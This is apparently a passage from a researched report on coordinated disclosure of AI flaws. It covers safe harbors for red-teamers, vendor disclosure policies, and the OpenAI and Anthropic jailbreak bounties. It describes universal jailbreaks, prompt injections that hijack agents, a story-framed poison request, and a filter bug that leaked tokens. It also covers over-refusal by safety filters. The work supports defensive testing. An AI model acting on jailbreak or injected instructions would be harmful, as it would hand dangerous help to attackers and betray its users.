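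The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In June 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, noted that the security research exemption was up for renewal. It now looks likely to be renewed, because the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review.

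The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its summary doesn't list them all, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers have asked again. Supporters of any new exemption must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents must reply by February 22, 2027. To answer Perlmutter's objection, AI researchers would need to identify a technical lock and show that the law against breaking it had stopped a study.

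### Closed accounts and the 2024 proposal

Perlmutter's diagnosis matches what many researchers say. Most major chatbots require an account, and users have to accept the company's terms to open one. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. A company could sue a researcher for breaking these terms, but it would probably struggle to prove damages from one poison recipe produced in a private test. It can close the researcher's account much more easily, without going to court.

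Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's contributors, found that the image generator Midjourney had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it difficult to open new accounts. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned people who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

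Longpre and colleagues also knew of researchers suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone too frightened to start, so it is hard to estimate how much research never happens. In a talk also called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers worry about their chances of being hired by these companies.

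Some researchers avoid the risk of having their accounts closed by testing models they can download and run on their own computers, such as Meta's Llama. But the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot with extra filters.

Longpre and colleagues therefore asked developers for a legal safe harbor and a technical one. The legal safe harbor resembles the one HackerOne later published. Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and reopen the account if the research was in good faith. The company also could not block research merely because the results might hurt it. Both safe harbors cover any AI system behavior that the usage policy forbids.

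After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", but the researchers found the new limits ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

HackerOne's safe harbor does not mention account suspensions. A company that adopts it exempts research from its terms, so closing a researcher's account for breaking those terms would be inconsistent. But many companies use automatic filters to detect misuse, and these can lock a researcher out before anyone checks whether the exemption applies. The safe harbor does not promise the researcher an appeal when this happens.

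### Misuse disguised as research

Developers worry that somebody who wants a poison recipe will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. It would cover only people who followed the developer's disclosure policy, so someone who sold the jailbreak or poisoned a neighbor would not be protected. It also would not make any illegal act legal.

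This is a good answer where lawsuits are concerned. A poisoner already faces a murder charge, so he is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit from an AI company. Giving up the right to sue honest researchers therefore reduces safety very little.

The answer is less convincing for account suspensions. A court can take a year to decide whether someone was a genuine researcher, but the developer has to decide immediately whether to keep answering an account that has asked about nerve agents forty times. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, an impostor could use that claim to gain more time.

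Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is for universities or nonprofits to vet researchers in advance. The researchers would get access through keys that the developer can trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. But a developer could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics, and a hobbyist might have no institution to vet her.

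The other is an appeals process, in which the developer can still suspend an account but has to explain why, review the case and restore access for genuine researchers. This seems the better minimum, because an impostor gains no extra time and an honest researcher loses perhaps a few days. Vetting in advance is probably worth the unfairness for tests that might produce usable instructions for a weapon, because an appeal can't take those instructions back once someone has them.

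### Evidence instead of motives

A safe harbor based on good faith also leaves room for disputes about motive. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic claimed "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. In their view, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. Otherwise, a company could promise protection and then deny it to a researcher whose findings it disliked.

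Longpre and Appel proposed a more concrete test in 2025. They argued that a company should commit to taking no legal action against a researcher unless it can point to evidence that she broke its rules of engagement. The researcher doesn't have to prove that her motives were good. For example, if a policy allows 500 messages a day and asks for a 30-day embargo, a researcher who sends 400 a day and waits 30 days is protected, even if the company suspects she mainly wants to embarrass it.

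HackerOne's text falls between these positions. Its guide rejects a unilateral decision by the company, but its definition still depends on whether the researcher used the findings "primarily" for security or safety.

The 2025 test would work poorly if a company's rules were badly written. A company that copied the ban on "repeatedly accessing the system" from the 2026 government guide would have evidence of a violation by almost every researcher. Longpre and Appel point out that terms against "automatic data collection" can also deter research. Few people would test for bias without automation, because they would have to type every conversation by hand. The company would also have to detect misconduct by dishonest researchers, since the promise holds whenever there is no evidence of a violation.

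### What no company can waive

A company can give up its own right to sue, but not anyone else's. If a retailer's chatbot leaks a customer's address, that customer keeps any rights she has under privacy law. The retailer also cannot release a researcher from a non-disclosure agreement with another company, or promise that a foreign prosecutor will not prosecute her.

Sexual images of children are the hardest case. Researchers have good reason to check whether an image generator will make them, and would normally save an example to prove the flaw. But making, keeping or sending such an image may itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues warn that deliberately asking a model for certain content can be illegal even when the purpose is to test its safeguards.

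US federal law against possessing such images covers computer-generated ones that are practically indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, and it has no general exception for research. It offers a narrow defense to someone who has fewer than three images, lets no one else see them, and promptly destroys them or gives law enforcement access to them. A researcher who followed an ordinary VDP and attached an image to her report would risk losing this defense. The defense also applies only to possession, so it wouldn't excuse her for producing the image on purpose.

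HackerOne's promise not to report researchers is also unsafe to rely on when the research involves apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires online providers that learn of such material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a company's disclosure policy cannot remove that duty.

In the UK, a person with a "legitimate reason" has a defense to possessing such an image, but not to making one. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups to test models for this material. The proposal would help authorized organizations, but not a customer who discovers the flaw by accident.

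Longpre and colleagues want governments to publish clear guidelines for tests that involve illegal content and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testers by law. Without such protection, an outsider who suspects this kind of flaw should describe the suspicion in words without trying to confirm it. The developer can check some of its safeguards without creating an image, for instance by testing whether a filter blocks the written request before it reaches the model.

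### One researcher and each layer of protection

Suppose Nadia, a graduate student in Ohio, wants to find out whether the retailer's chatbot offers smaller refunds to people with foreign-sounding names. The retailer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and put the chatbot in scope, but the model's developer has made no such promise.

Nadia opens twenty accounts under invented names. She uses a script to hold 600 conversations about a broken kettle, asking in each what refund the customer would get. She never accepts the money, because that would turn the test into fraud. The retailer's terms forbid false names and scripts, but it has waived such restrictions for good-faith research. Since the waiver applies only "on a limited basis", she emails the retailer her plan before she starts.

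Nadia faces little risk under the CFAA, because the chat window is open to all customers and the retailer has authorized the research. If Perlmutter is right, Section 1201 doesn't apply. The Justice Department's policy may not cover a study of bias, but she hardly needs it, since a prosecutor would struggle to show that her access was unauthorized.

On the second day, the retailer's fraud filter locks twelve of Nadia's accounts. She can ask the security team to reopen them, but HackerOne's safe harbor doesn't oblige the retailer to do so. The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would have given her a way to appeal. As it is, she may have to stop with too few conversations to prove anything.

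The developer also notices the unusual traffic. Nadia used the retailer's chatbot and never accepted the developer's terms, so the developer probably cannot sue her for breaking them. It could still restrict the retailer's access to the model. If Nadia repeated the test through her own account with the developer, its terms would bind her and the retailer's promise would not protect her.

In one conversation, the chatbot gives her what looks like a real customer's address. She stops the script, reports the leak and deletes her copy once the retailer has what it needs. The retailer has promised not to sue her for this, but it cannot make that promise on the customer's behalf.

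Nadia has also noticed that the retailer's app can show clothes on a photo a customer uploads. She worries that someone could use the feature to undress a picture of a child. None of her protections allow her to test this, so she explains the concern in her report without uploading anything.

The security team reopens her accounts, and Nadia finishes the study, which shows that customers with foreign-sounding names get lower offers. When she tells the retailer that she plans to publish, its lawyer replies that she was after publicity and had never acted in good faith. Under HackerOne's guide, the retailer may not decide this alone, but the guide doesn't name anyone else who could. Under the 2025 proposal, the lawyer would have to show which rule she had broken.

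## What 264 AI vendors accept as a reportable flaw

Nadia could study the retailer's chatbot because the retailer had put it in scope and promised to protect research on more than security bugs. In 2025, few AI companies had policies that made clear whether a study like hers was welcome. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. Of these vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for vulnerability reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their disclosure policies. The policy data end in August 2025, before Google rewrote its AI rules and HackerOne published its AI safe harbor.

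### How the researchers chose vendors and read their policies

Many companies claim to sell AI because it helps their marketing, so Piao and colleagues started from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They used nine categories, including model providers, generative AI apps and coding assistants, and counted each company once. Companies that only install a chatbot on their website didn't qualify. A preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggested that their policies did not yet address AI flaws. The share of companies whose policies do so is therefore probably below 18% among all companies that use AI.

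For each vendor, the researchers looked for a security.txt file, checked the main bug bounty platforms and searched the web. They may have missed some channels, but a person trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too. They found 168 policies. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no payment, and another 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

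The researchers divided each policy into up to 15 elements, such as scope, forbidden actions and safe harbor, mostly by following its headings. From the 48 policies that mention AI, they extracted 422 passages and labeled them by theme. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages, and their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher labeled the rest. The team also used archived copies of the policies to trace 205 AI-related changes since 2018.

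### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 vendors proactive because they explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, describe the reports they want in some detail. Skyscanner, a travel company, supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or types of attack to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, keep AI issues out of their main programs but offer another way to report them, such as a form or an email address, without a reward.

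Reports sent to an alternative address can go unanswered. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks researchers to email problems with its models to a safety address. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, emailed that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). His co-author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers.

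The largest group, 115 vendors, accepts reports but has policies that don't mention AI. This doesn't always mean they refuse AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI clause but still patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that the model reads. Of the 115 vendors, 49 use platforms such as HackerOne, where a finder can select an AI category when submitting a report but still can't tell whether the vendor wants AI reports.

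The restrictive profile contains 103 vendors, 96 of which are there because they have no reporting channel. Some of these may never have thought about disclosure. The other seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while Nubank, a bank, excluded applications based on language models only "temporarily". Together with the 46 proactive vendors, these seven make 53 with a position on AI, five more than the study's main count of 48.

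These labels are a poor guide to how a vendor will treat a particular flaw. Google, for example, is among the most supportive vendors in the study but excludes jailbreaks. The type of company is somewhat more informative. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel, while 68% of data science and machine learning platform vendors had no channel.

### Safe harbor and response times

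Policies that mention AI are also more thorough in other ways. Safe harbor appears in 67% of them (32 of 48), compared with 18% of policies that don't mention AI (22 of 120). Commitments on response times appear in 65% (31 of 48) of policies that mention AI and 31% (37 of 120) of those that don't.

The vendors that publish only a contact address explain little of the gap. Even if all 21 belong to the group that doesn't mention AI, leaving them out would raise that group's safe harbor rate only from 18% to 22%. More likely, companies with experienced security teams write fuller policies and also considered AI sooner. If so, adding a paragraph on AI to a bare policy will not make a company more likely to protect researchers or answer them.

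A safe harbor clause in a policy that mentions AI may also fail to cover AI research, because some policies mention AI only to exclude it. The study recorded only whether the clause was present, but a researcher like Nadia also needs to know whether it covers AI research.

Vendors that accept AI flaws usually seem to reward them at least as well as ordinary bugs. The study found 33 bug bounties with public reward information for AI reports. Twenty used the same scale as for ordinary bugs, nine paid more than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

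### What the policies accept and exclude

Piao and colleagues counted 140 explicit statements that a type of AI flaw was in or out of scope. Five of the 18 types show the pattern.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
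| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the counts, because the paper's text gives two rates for harmful output (45% and 42%) and two for hallucination (17% and 14%). With so few mentions, a single vendor can change the percentages substantially. If one of the six vendors that excluded hallucinations included them instead, the share in scope would double to 29%. The great majority of the 264 vendors don't mention any of these flaws, so the table describes only those that took a position.

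The figure for harmful output is probably too high, because the category also includes insecure output. This can mean an ordinary security problem, such as an application trusting the model's output and running it as code. Elsewhere the researchers estimate that only 5% of all vendors accept reports of discrimination, toxic content or misinformation.

Policies most often put a flaw in scope when they describe it by the security goal it violates, such as keeping each customer's data separate (29 of 32 mentions, or 91%). The share is 69% (40 of 58) for attacks described by how they work on the model, and 50% (25 of 50) for problems with what the model produces. Piao and colleagues conclude that many vendors see AI as a new way to cause familiar kinds of damage and think their existing policies can handle it.

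The same finding can therefore be in or out of scope depending on how the researcher describes it. Suppose Dana had told her sad story to a vendor's chatbot and it had given her a stranger's address. If she reports this as a jailbreak, the vendor may point to its list of exclusions, but nearly every vendor that has a channel should accept a report of unauthorized access to customer data. She should mention the data exposure in the title and leave the sad story for the steps to reproduce it.

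### Comparing policies with incidents and research

The researchers also checked whether the policies cover the failures that occur in practice. Among 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found 320 involving 47 of the 264 vendors. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of these incidents, security attacks and a lack of capability or robustness for 29%, and privacy breaches for 11%. The policies, by contrast, concentrate on security and privacy.

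The mismatch is real but probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults someone than a data leak that a company quietly fixes. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

Their review of 260 academic papers supports a weaker conclusion. More than half dealt with technical attacks, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data. But all the papers came from four computer security conferences, where one would expect these attacks to dominate. Researchers who study discrimination by AI often publish elsewhere.

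Vendors were also slow to mention attacks that academics had already demonstrated. A paper on copying a model by sending it many queries appeared in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors might have accepted such a report earlier under their general rules. The study lists the software company Asana as the first to accept reports of prompt injection, in 2020. That date is doubtful because the term only came into use in 2022, so vendors may have been slower to accept these reports than the study suggests.

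### Why vendors turn reports away

Seven vendors excluded some AI flaws because the model was behaving as expected. That is a fair reason to reject a report about one wrong fact, but a company can expect failures without finding them acceptable. A company that trained its model to refuse to give poison recipes doesn't want it to provide them. Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell checker to stop correcting an abusive letter. That comparison is a better fit for a model that corrects the letter's grammar than for one that writes the abuse.

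Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. Amazon, for example, sees "no clear application security impact" in some issues of responsible AI use. That is correct under the usual definition of a vulnerability, and it applies to the biased refunds too. But it only means that such reports don't belong under a security policy, and a company can write a separate policy to cover them.

Google did so for what it calls abuse risks, which are features that people can misuse to cause harm. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a researcher could earn up to $13,337 for showing, for example, how to manipulate a business's Google Maps rating with fake reviews. The quotation in the study's title comes from these rules, where Google was explaining why it had a program for abuse risks. A feature that people can misuse usually shouldn't be switched off, so it needs safeguards,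 and Google wanted researchers to report missing ones. Piao and colleagues instead cite the quotation as a reason for keeping content problems out of scope.

The same rules nevertheless excluded jailbreaks in a user's "own session". Google explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that the effect on users is hard to assess when a jailbreak typically affects only the person who typed it. That is reasonable if someone gets a chatbot to swear at him, but a poison recipe can be used to harm other people. Google itself accepts that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and attacks.

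Google also found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because it pays only the first person to report a bug. This difficulty affects only payment, since a company can read a report, thank the sender and fix what it can without deciding who was first.

Five vendors, including Meta, gave poor reproducibility as a reason. Google explained that when its staff can't reproduce an output, they don't know whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the output appears once in a hundred attempts.

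This is much easier if the report states how often the output appears, as Longpre and Appel recommend. By the same formula as for rediscovery, a flaw that appears in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 299. A script can run 299 attempts unattended. If the flaw never appears, the reported rate was probably too high or the model has changed.

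The script can't show which. As Google points out, closely related models can answer differently, and a flaw can disappear and return as the company adjusts its model. Usually only the vendor knows which version produced an answer, so the vendor has to solve this, perhaps by giving each conversation a reference number that the finder can quote.

Google has had fairly encouraging results with the AI reports it accepts. It received more than 140 in the program's first year, and about one in six led a product team to act, similar to the rate for its other reports. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so these figures don't show how useful jailbreak reports would be.

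### Whether a developer can patch a jailbreak

The most serious objection is that problems with a model may be impossible to patch. OpenAI argued that they are not separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly. Google suggested that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they disagree and claim that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

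Both claims could be true. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that hides a request for a poison recipe inside a story about a chemistry teacher. The developer could write similar prompts with other poisons, characters and languages, and train a filter on them. If the filter works, it will also stop many versions that nobody has written yet. A month later, someone may find a new jailbreak by writing the request in code, but the first report will still have led to blocking far more than one prompt.

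For a disclosure policy, the value of a single report matters more than whether a complete fix exists. The maintainers of curl repair each bug they confirm, even though nobody expects to find the last one. However, their repair reliably removed the reported bug, while an AI vendor's filter may not remove the reported flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show how often blocking a whole class of jailbreaks works. They mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The large number supports Google's fear that the supply of jailbreaks is endless. But the difference between the models suggests that some defenses work much better than others, which would be odd if jailbreaks couldn't be fixed. Gleave also has an interest in more testing, because testing models is his organization's work.

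A developer could check the claim by blocking a reported class and then asking outsiders who have not seen the filter to get around it. It should record how many succeed, how long they need, and how many harmless questions the filter refuses. Refusals matter because a filter that blocks every mention of chemistry would stop the jailbreak but also refuse students' ordinary chemistry questions. GitHub, one of four vendors that excluded some flaws as low risk, described its decision as a trade-off between security and usability.

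The argument is different for false or biased answers, because an innocent question about returns can lead to an invented policy, leaving the developer no suspicious prompt to filter. But a flaw that the model's developer can't patch may be easy to repair in the product built on it. The retailer can show customers the text of its real returns policy and calculate refunds with ordinary code that doesn't use the customer's name.

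### Where Google sends content problems

On October 6, 2025, Google moved its AI rules from its Abuse program to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope. In-scope attacks include those that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or extract a model's parameters. Google pays a basic reward of up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a major product, such as the Gemini app.

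The exclusion of prompt injections is probably narrower than it sounds. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email that makes Google's assistant forward the victim's private messages. This attack uses a prompt injection, but it results in a leak of sensitive data, which Google accepts as a reportable flaw.

Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that these buttons record details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. The details also make the behavior easier to reproduce than it would be from an emailed screenshot, which contains few of them.

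Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, which let them give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", or report that the model had taken a harmful action. They got no acknowledgement and couldn't track what happened next. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action. Neither the buttons nor the form had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

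The buttons would work tolerably for a mistake like the invented returns policy, which is fully visible in a single conversation. They would not work for the biased refunds, because that bias can be seen only by comparing conversations. They are also a bad way to report a universal jailbreak, because Google needs to know which other requests the same method works on.

The arrangement also weakens Google's case for an embargo. To qualify for a reward, researchers must give Google time to fix a bug before publishing it. A jailbreak can't earn a reward, so its finder has no financial reason to wait.

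In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Google, Meta and SpaceXAI among the developers that exclude jailbreaks. Google's latest announcement about its reward programs covers the automatic publication of reports and doesn't mention content problems. In 2024, Google had planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate them and recognize duplicates. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks.

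## The OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for safety flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks only through private programs, which both companies now limit to jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety flaws other than jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty

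In 2024, OpenAI took reports about model behavior through a feedback form and didn't pay for them. On March 25, 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for "meaningful abuse and safety risks" that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program runs on Bugcrowd alongside OpenAI's security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The teams behind the two programs sort the reports and can move any that were submitted to the wrong one.

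Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by browsing websites or sending email. OpenAI accepts reports of text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of agents doing something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, or causing other plausible and material harm. The remaining categories, which have less to do with users' safety, cover answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, such as details of a model's reasoning, and ways to get around account controls, such as evading a ban.

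For hijacked agents, OpenAI says the behavior "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". This rule spares triage staff from chasing outputs they may never see again, which was one of Google's complaints about AI reports. But a flaw can be dangerous even if it is hard to reproduce. If a planted instruction in an email hijacks the recipient's assistant one time in five, it fails OpenAI's test, yet a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people with such assistants would hijack about 200 assistants. The announcement also gives no minimum number of attempts, and five successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of the true rate. A lower threshold would make more sense for attacks that someone can send in bulk, as long as the researcher supplies a record of every attempt.

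OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An agent that buys a plane ticket without asking would probably qualify, because OpenAI could add a confirmation screen. A chatbot that gives worse advice to people with foreign-sounding names might not, if the only remedy is to retrain the model and see whether the advice improves.

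Coordinated disclosure generally assumes that a patch is possible, and OpenAI pays only for flaws that can be patched. This is a defensible rule for payment, but it would be a bad way to decide which reports to read, because outsiders often can't see whether a fault lies in the model or in the code around it. A company should also want to know about harmful flaws that have no easy remedy.

OpenAI's announcement is a little unclear about which jailbreaks it excludes. One passage puts jailbreaks out of scope without qualification, but another excludes only "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. A researcher whose jailbreak gets a model to help with a serious crime can't be sure which passage applies.

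SecurityWeek reported a maximum payment of $7,500 for high-severity safety issues that a researcher can reproduce consistently. OpenAI can pay far more for security bugs, up to $172,000 with bonuses for an exceptional one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A researcher who can plausibly describe a hijacked agent as a security bug therefore has good reason to do so.

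### OpenAI's private biology bounties

In OpenAI's biology bounties, participants try to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question on OpenAI's list, starting from an empty chat.

The series began in July 2025 with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which had ten questions on biology and chemistry. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and the number of questions, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions and no longer mentioned the $10,000 prize. It covered only the model in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding tool.

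On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these separate rounds into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Since July 27, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience. In the earlier rounds, OpenAI also invited biology testers it had already vetted.

Until the July change, the main prize was only for the first universal jailbreak. Someone who came second with a different method might receive a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, or nothing. The NDA covered that person's findings either way.

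None of these announcements states how many people took part in an earlier round, how many hours they spent testing, or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted to attract better testers, or because somebody had and it wanted to find more jailbreaks. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use the bounties to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

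### Anthropic's two early trials

Anthropic has published much more about its early bounties. They targeted a set of filters that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes. One filter checks what the user types, and another checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples, which it generates from a list of permitted and forbidden content called a constitution. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. When somebody reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the filters without retraining Claude, so patching is more practical than it would be without the filters.

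*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first trial, which ran for two months in 2024 on HackerOne. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". It gave them ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, chosen so that they were not hazardous in themselves.

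To grade the answers, the researchers first had a model without safeguards answer the same questions. Another model then checked how many of the important details appeared in the jailbroken answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from the model without safeguards. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, so participants could earn money without finding a universal jailbreak. For most of the trial, participants could try once more after learning which of their answers had passed.

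The second trial was a public demo, in which anyone could attack the filters from February 3 to 10, 2025. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

| | Private trial, 2024 | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level, out of 13,960 users |
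| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours by the 339; over 10,000 by all users |
| Criterion for success | One jailbreak that answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all eight questions |
| Outcome | None in 113 reports | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case; two more people answered every question by other means |
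| Total paid | $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys | $55,000 |

The filters in Anthropic's private trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a chatbot that a company could sell. This makes the trial's result less impressive, though it looks better than the demo's. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and it seems to have used filters of this kind in the demo. Four participants got past them after five days.

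Anthropic pointed out that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. These are fair points about how hard a jailbreak is to find, but they matter less once someone has found one and shared it.

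The private trial offered a bounty for bad model behavior, but it also turned up a conventional software bug that Anthropic could reproduce and fix. The bug let up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) reach the user after the filter had flagged the answer, and an attacker would not have cared which part had failed. One participant had benefited from the bug, so their report first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak.

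Grading caused problems in both trials. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the filters, so some answers with high scores were less useful than they looked. In the demo, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic later calculated that a corrected grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

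### Later rounds and Anthropic's current terms

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only round to test updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak. The round ended on May 18, and participants moved to a new program for Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports later tests with eight questions. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so people could actually use a chatbot with them, which makes this result more impressive than that of the private trial of 2024. But the two results are not directly comparable, because full detail is a stricter criterion than the half detail for which Anthropic paid in 2024.

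When the researchers counted attacks, they left out users whose requests the filters had refused 5% of the time or less. Some of these users might have joined the bounty to use a free model for something else, which is one practical reason to vet applicants.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, sets out the current terms. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants can report at any time and get free access to a model with the same filters as Anthropic's most advanced model. Anthropic decides what to pay by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal grading rubric. It may store, use and publish submissions, but participants need permission to publish them.

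| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Public, on Bugcrowd | By application | By application, on HackerOne |
| Scope | Agents, proprietary information, account controls; other flaws case by case | Universal biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Universal biology jailbreaks of Anthropic's filters |
| Grading | Hijacking must work at least half the time | Must defeat OpenAI's fixed biology challenge | Internal rubric for detail and accuracy |
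| Highest payment | $7,500 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Publication | Same rules as the security bounty, with additions | NDA | NDA; Anthropic's consent needed even after a fix |

When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, the rules forbade researchers from publishing what they reported, according to TechTarget. A 2024 version of the rules referred researchers to Bugcrowd's standard disclosure terms.

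### What the participants may not say

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They quote the terms correctly. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without express consent. In the three rounds up to April 2026, OpenAI's wording was "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In its July announcement, OpenAI says only that participants will sign an NDA. None of these summaries gives an end date for the NDA.

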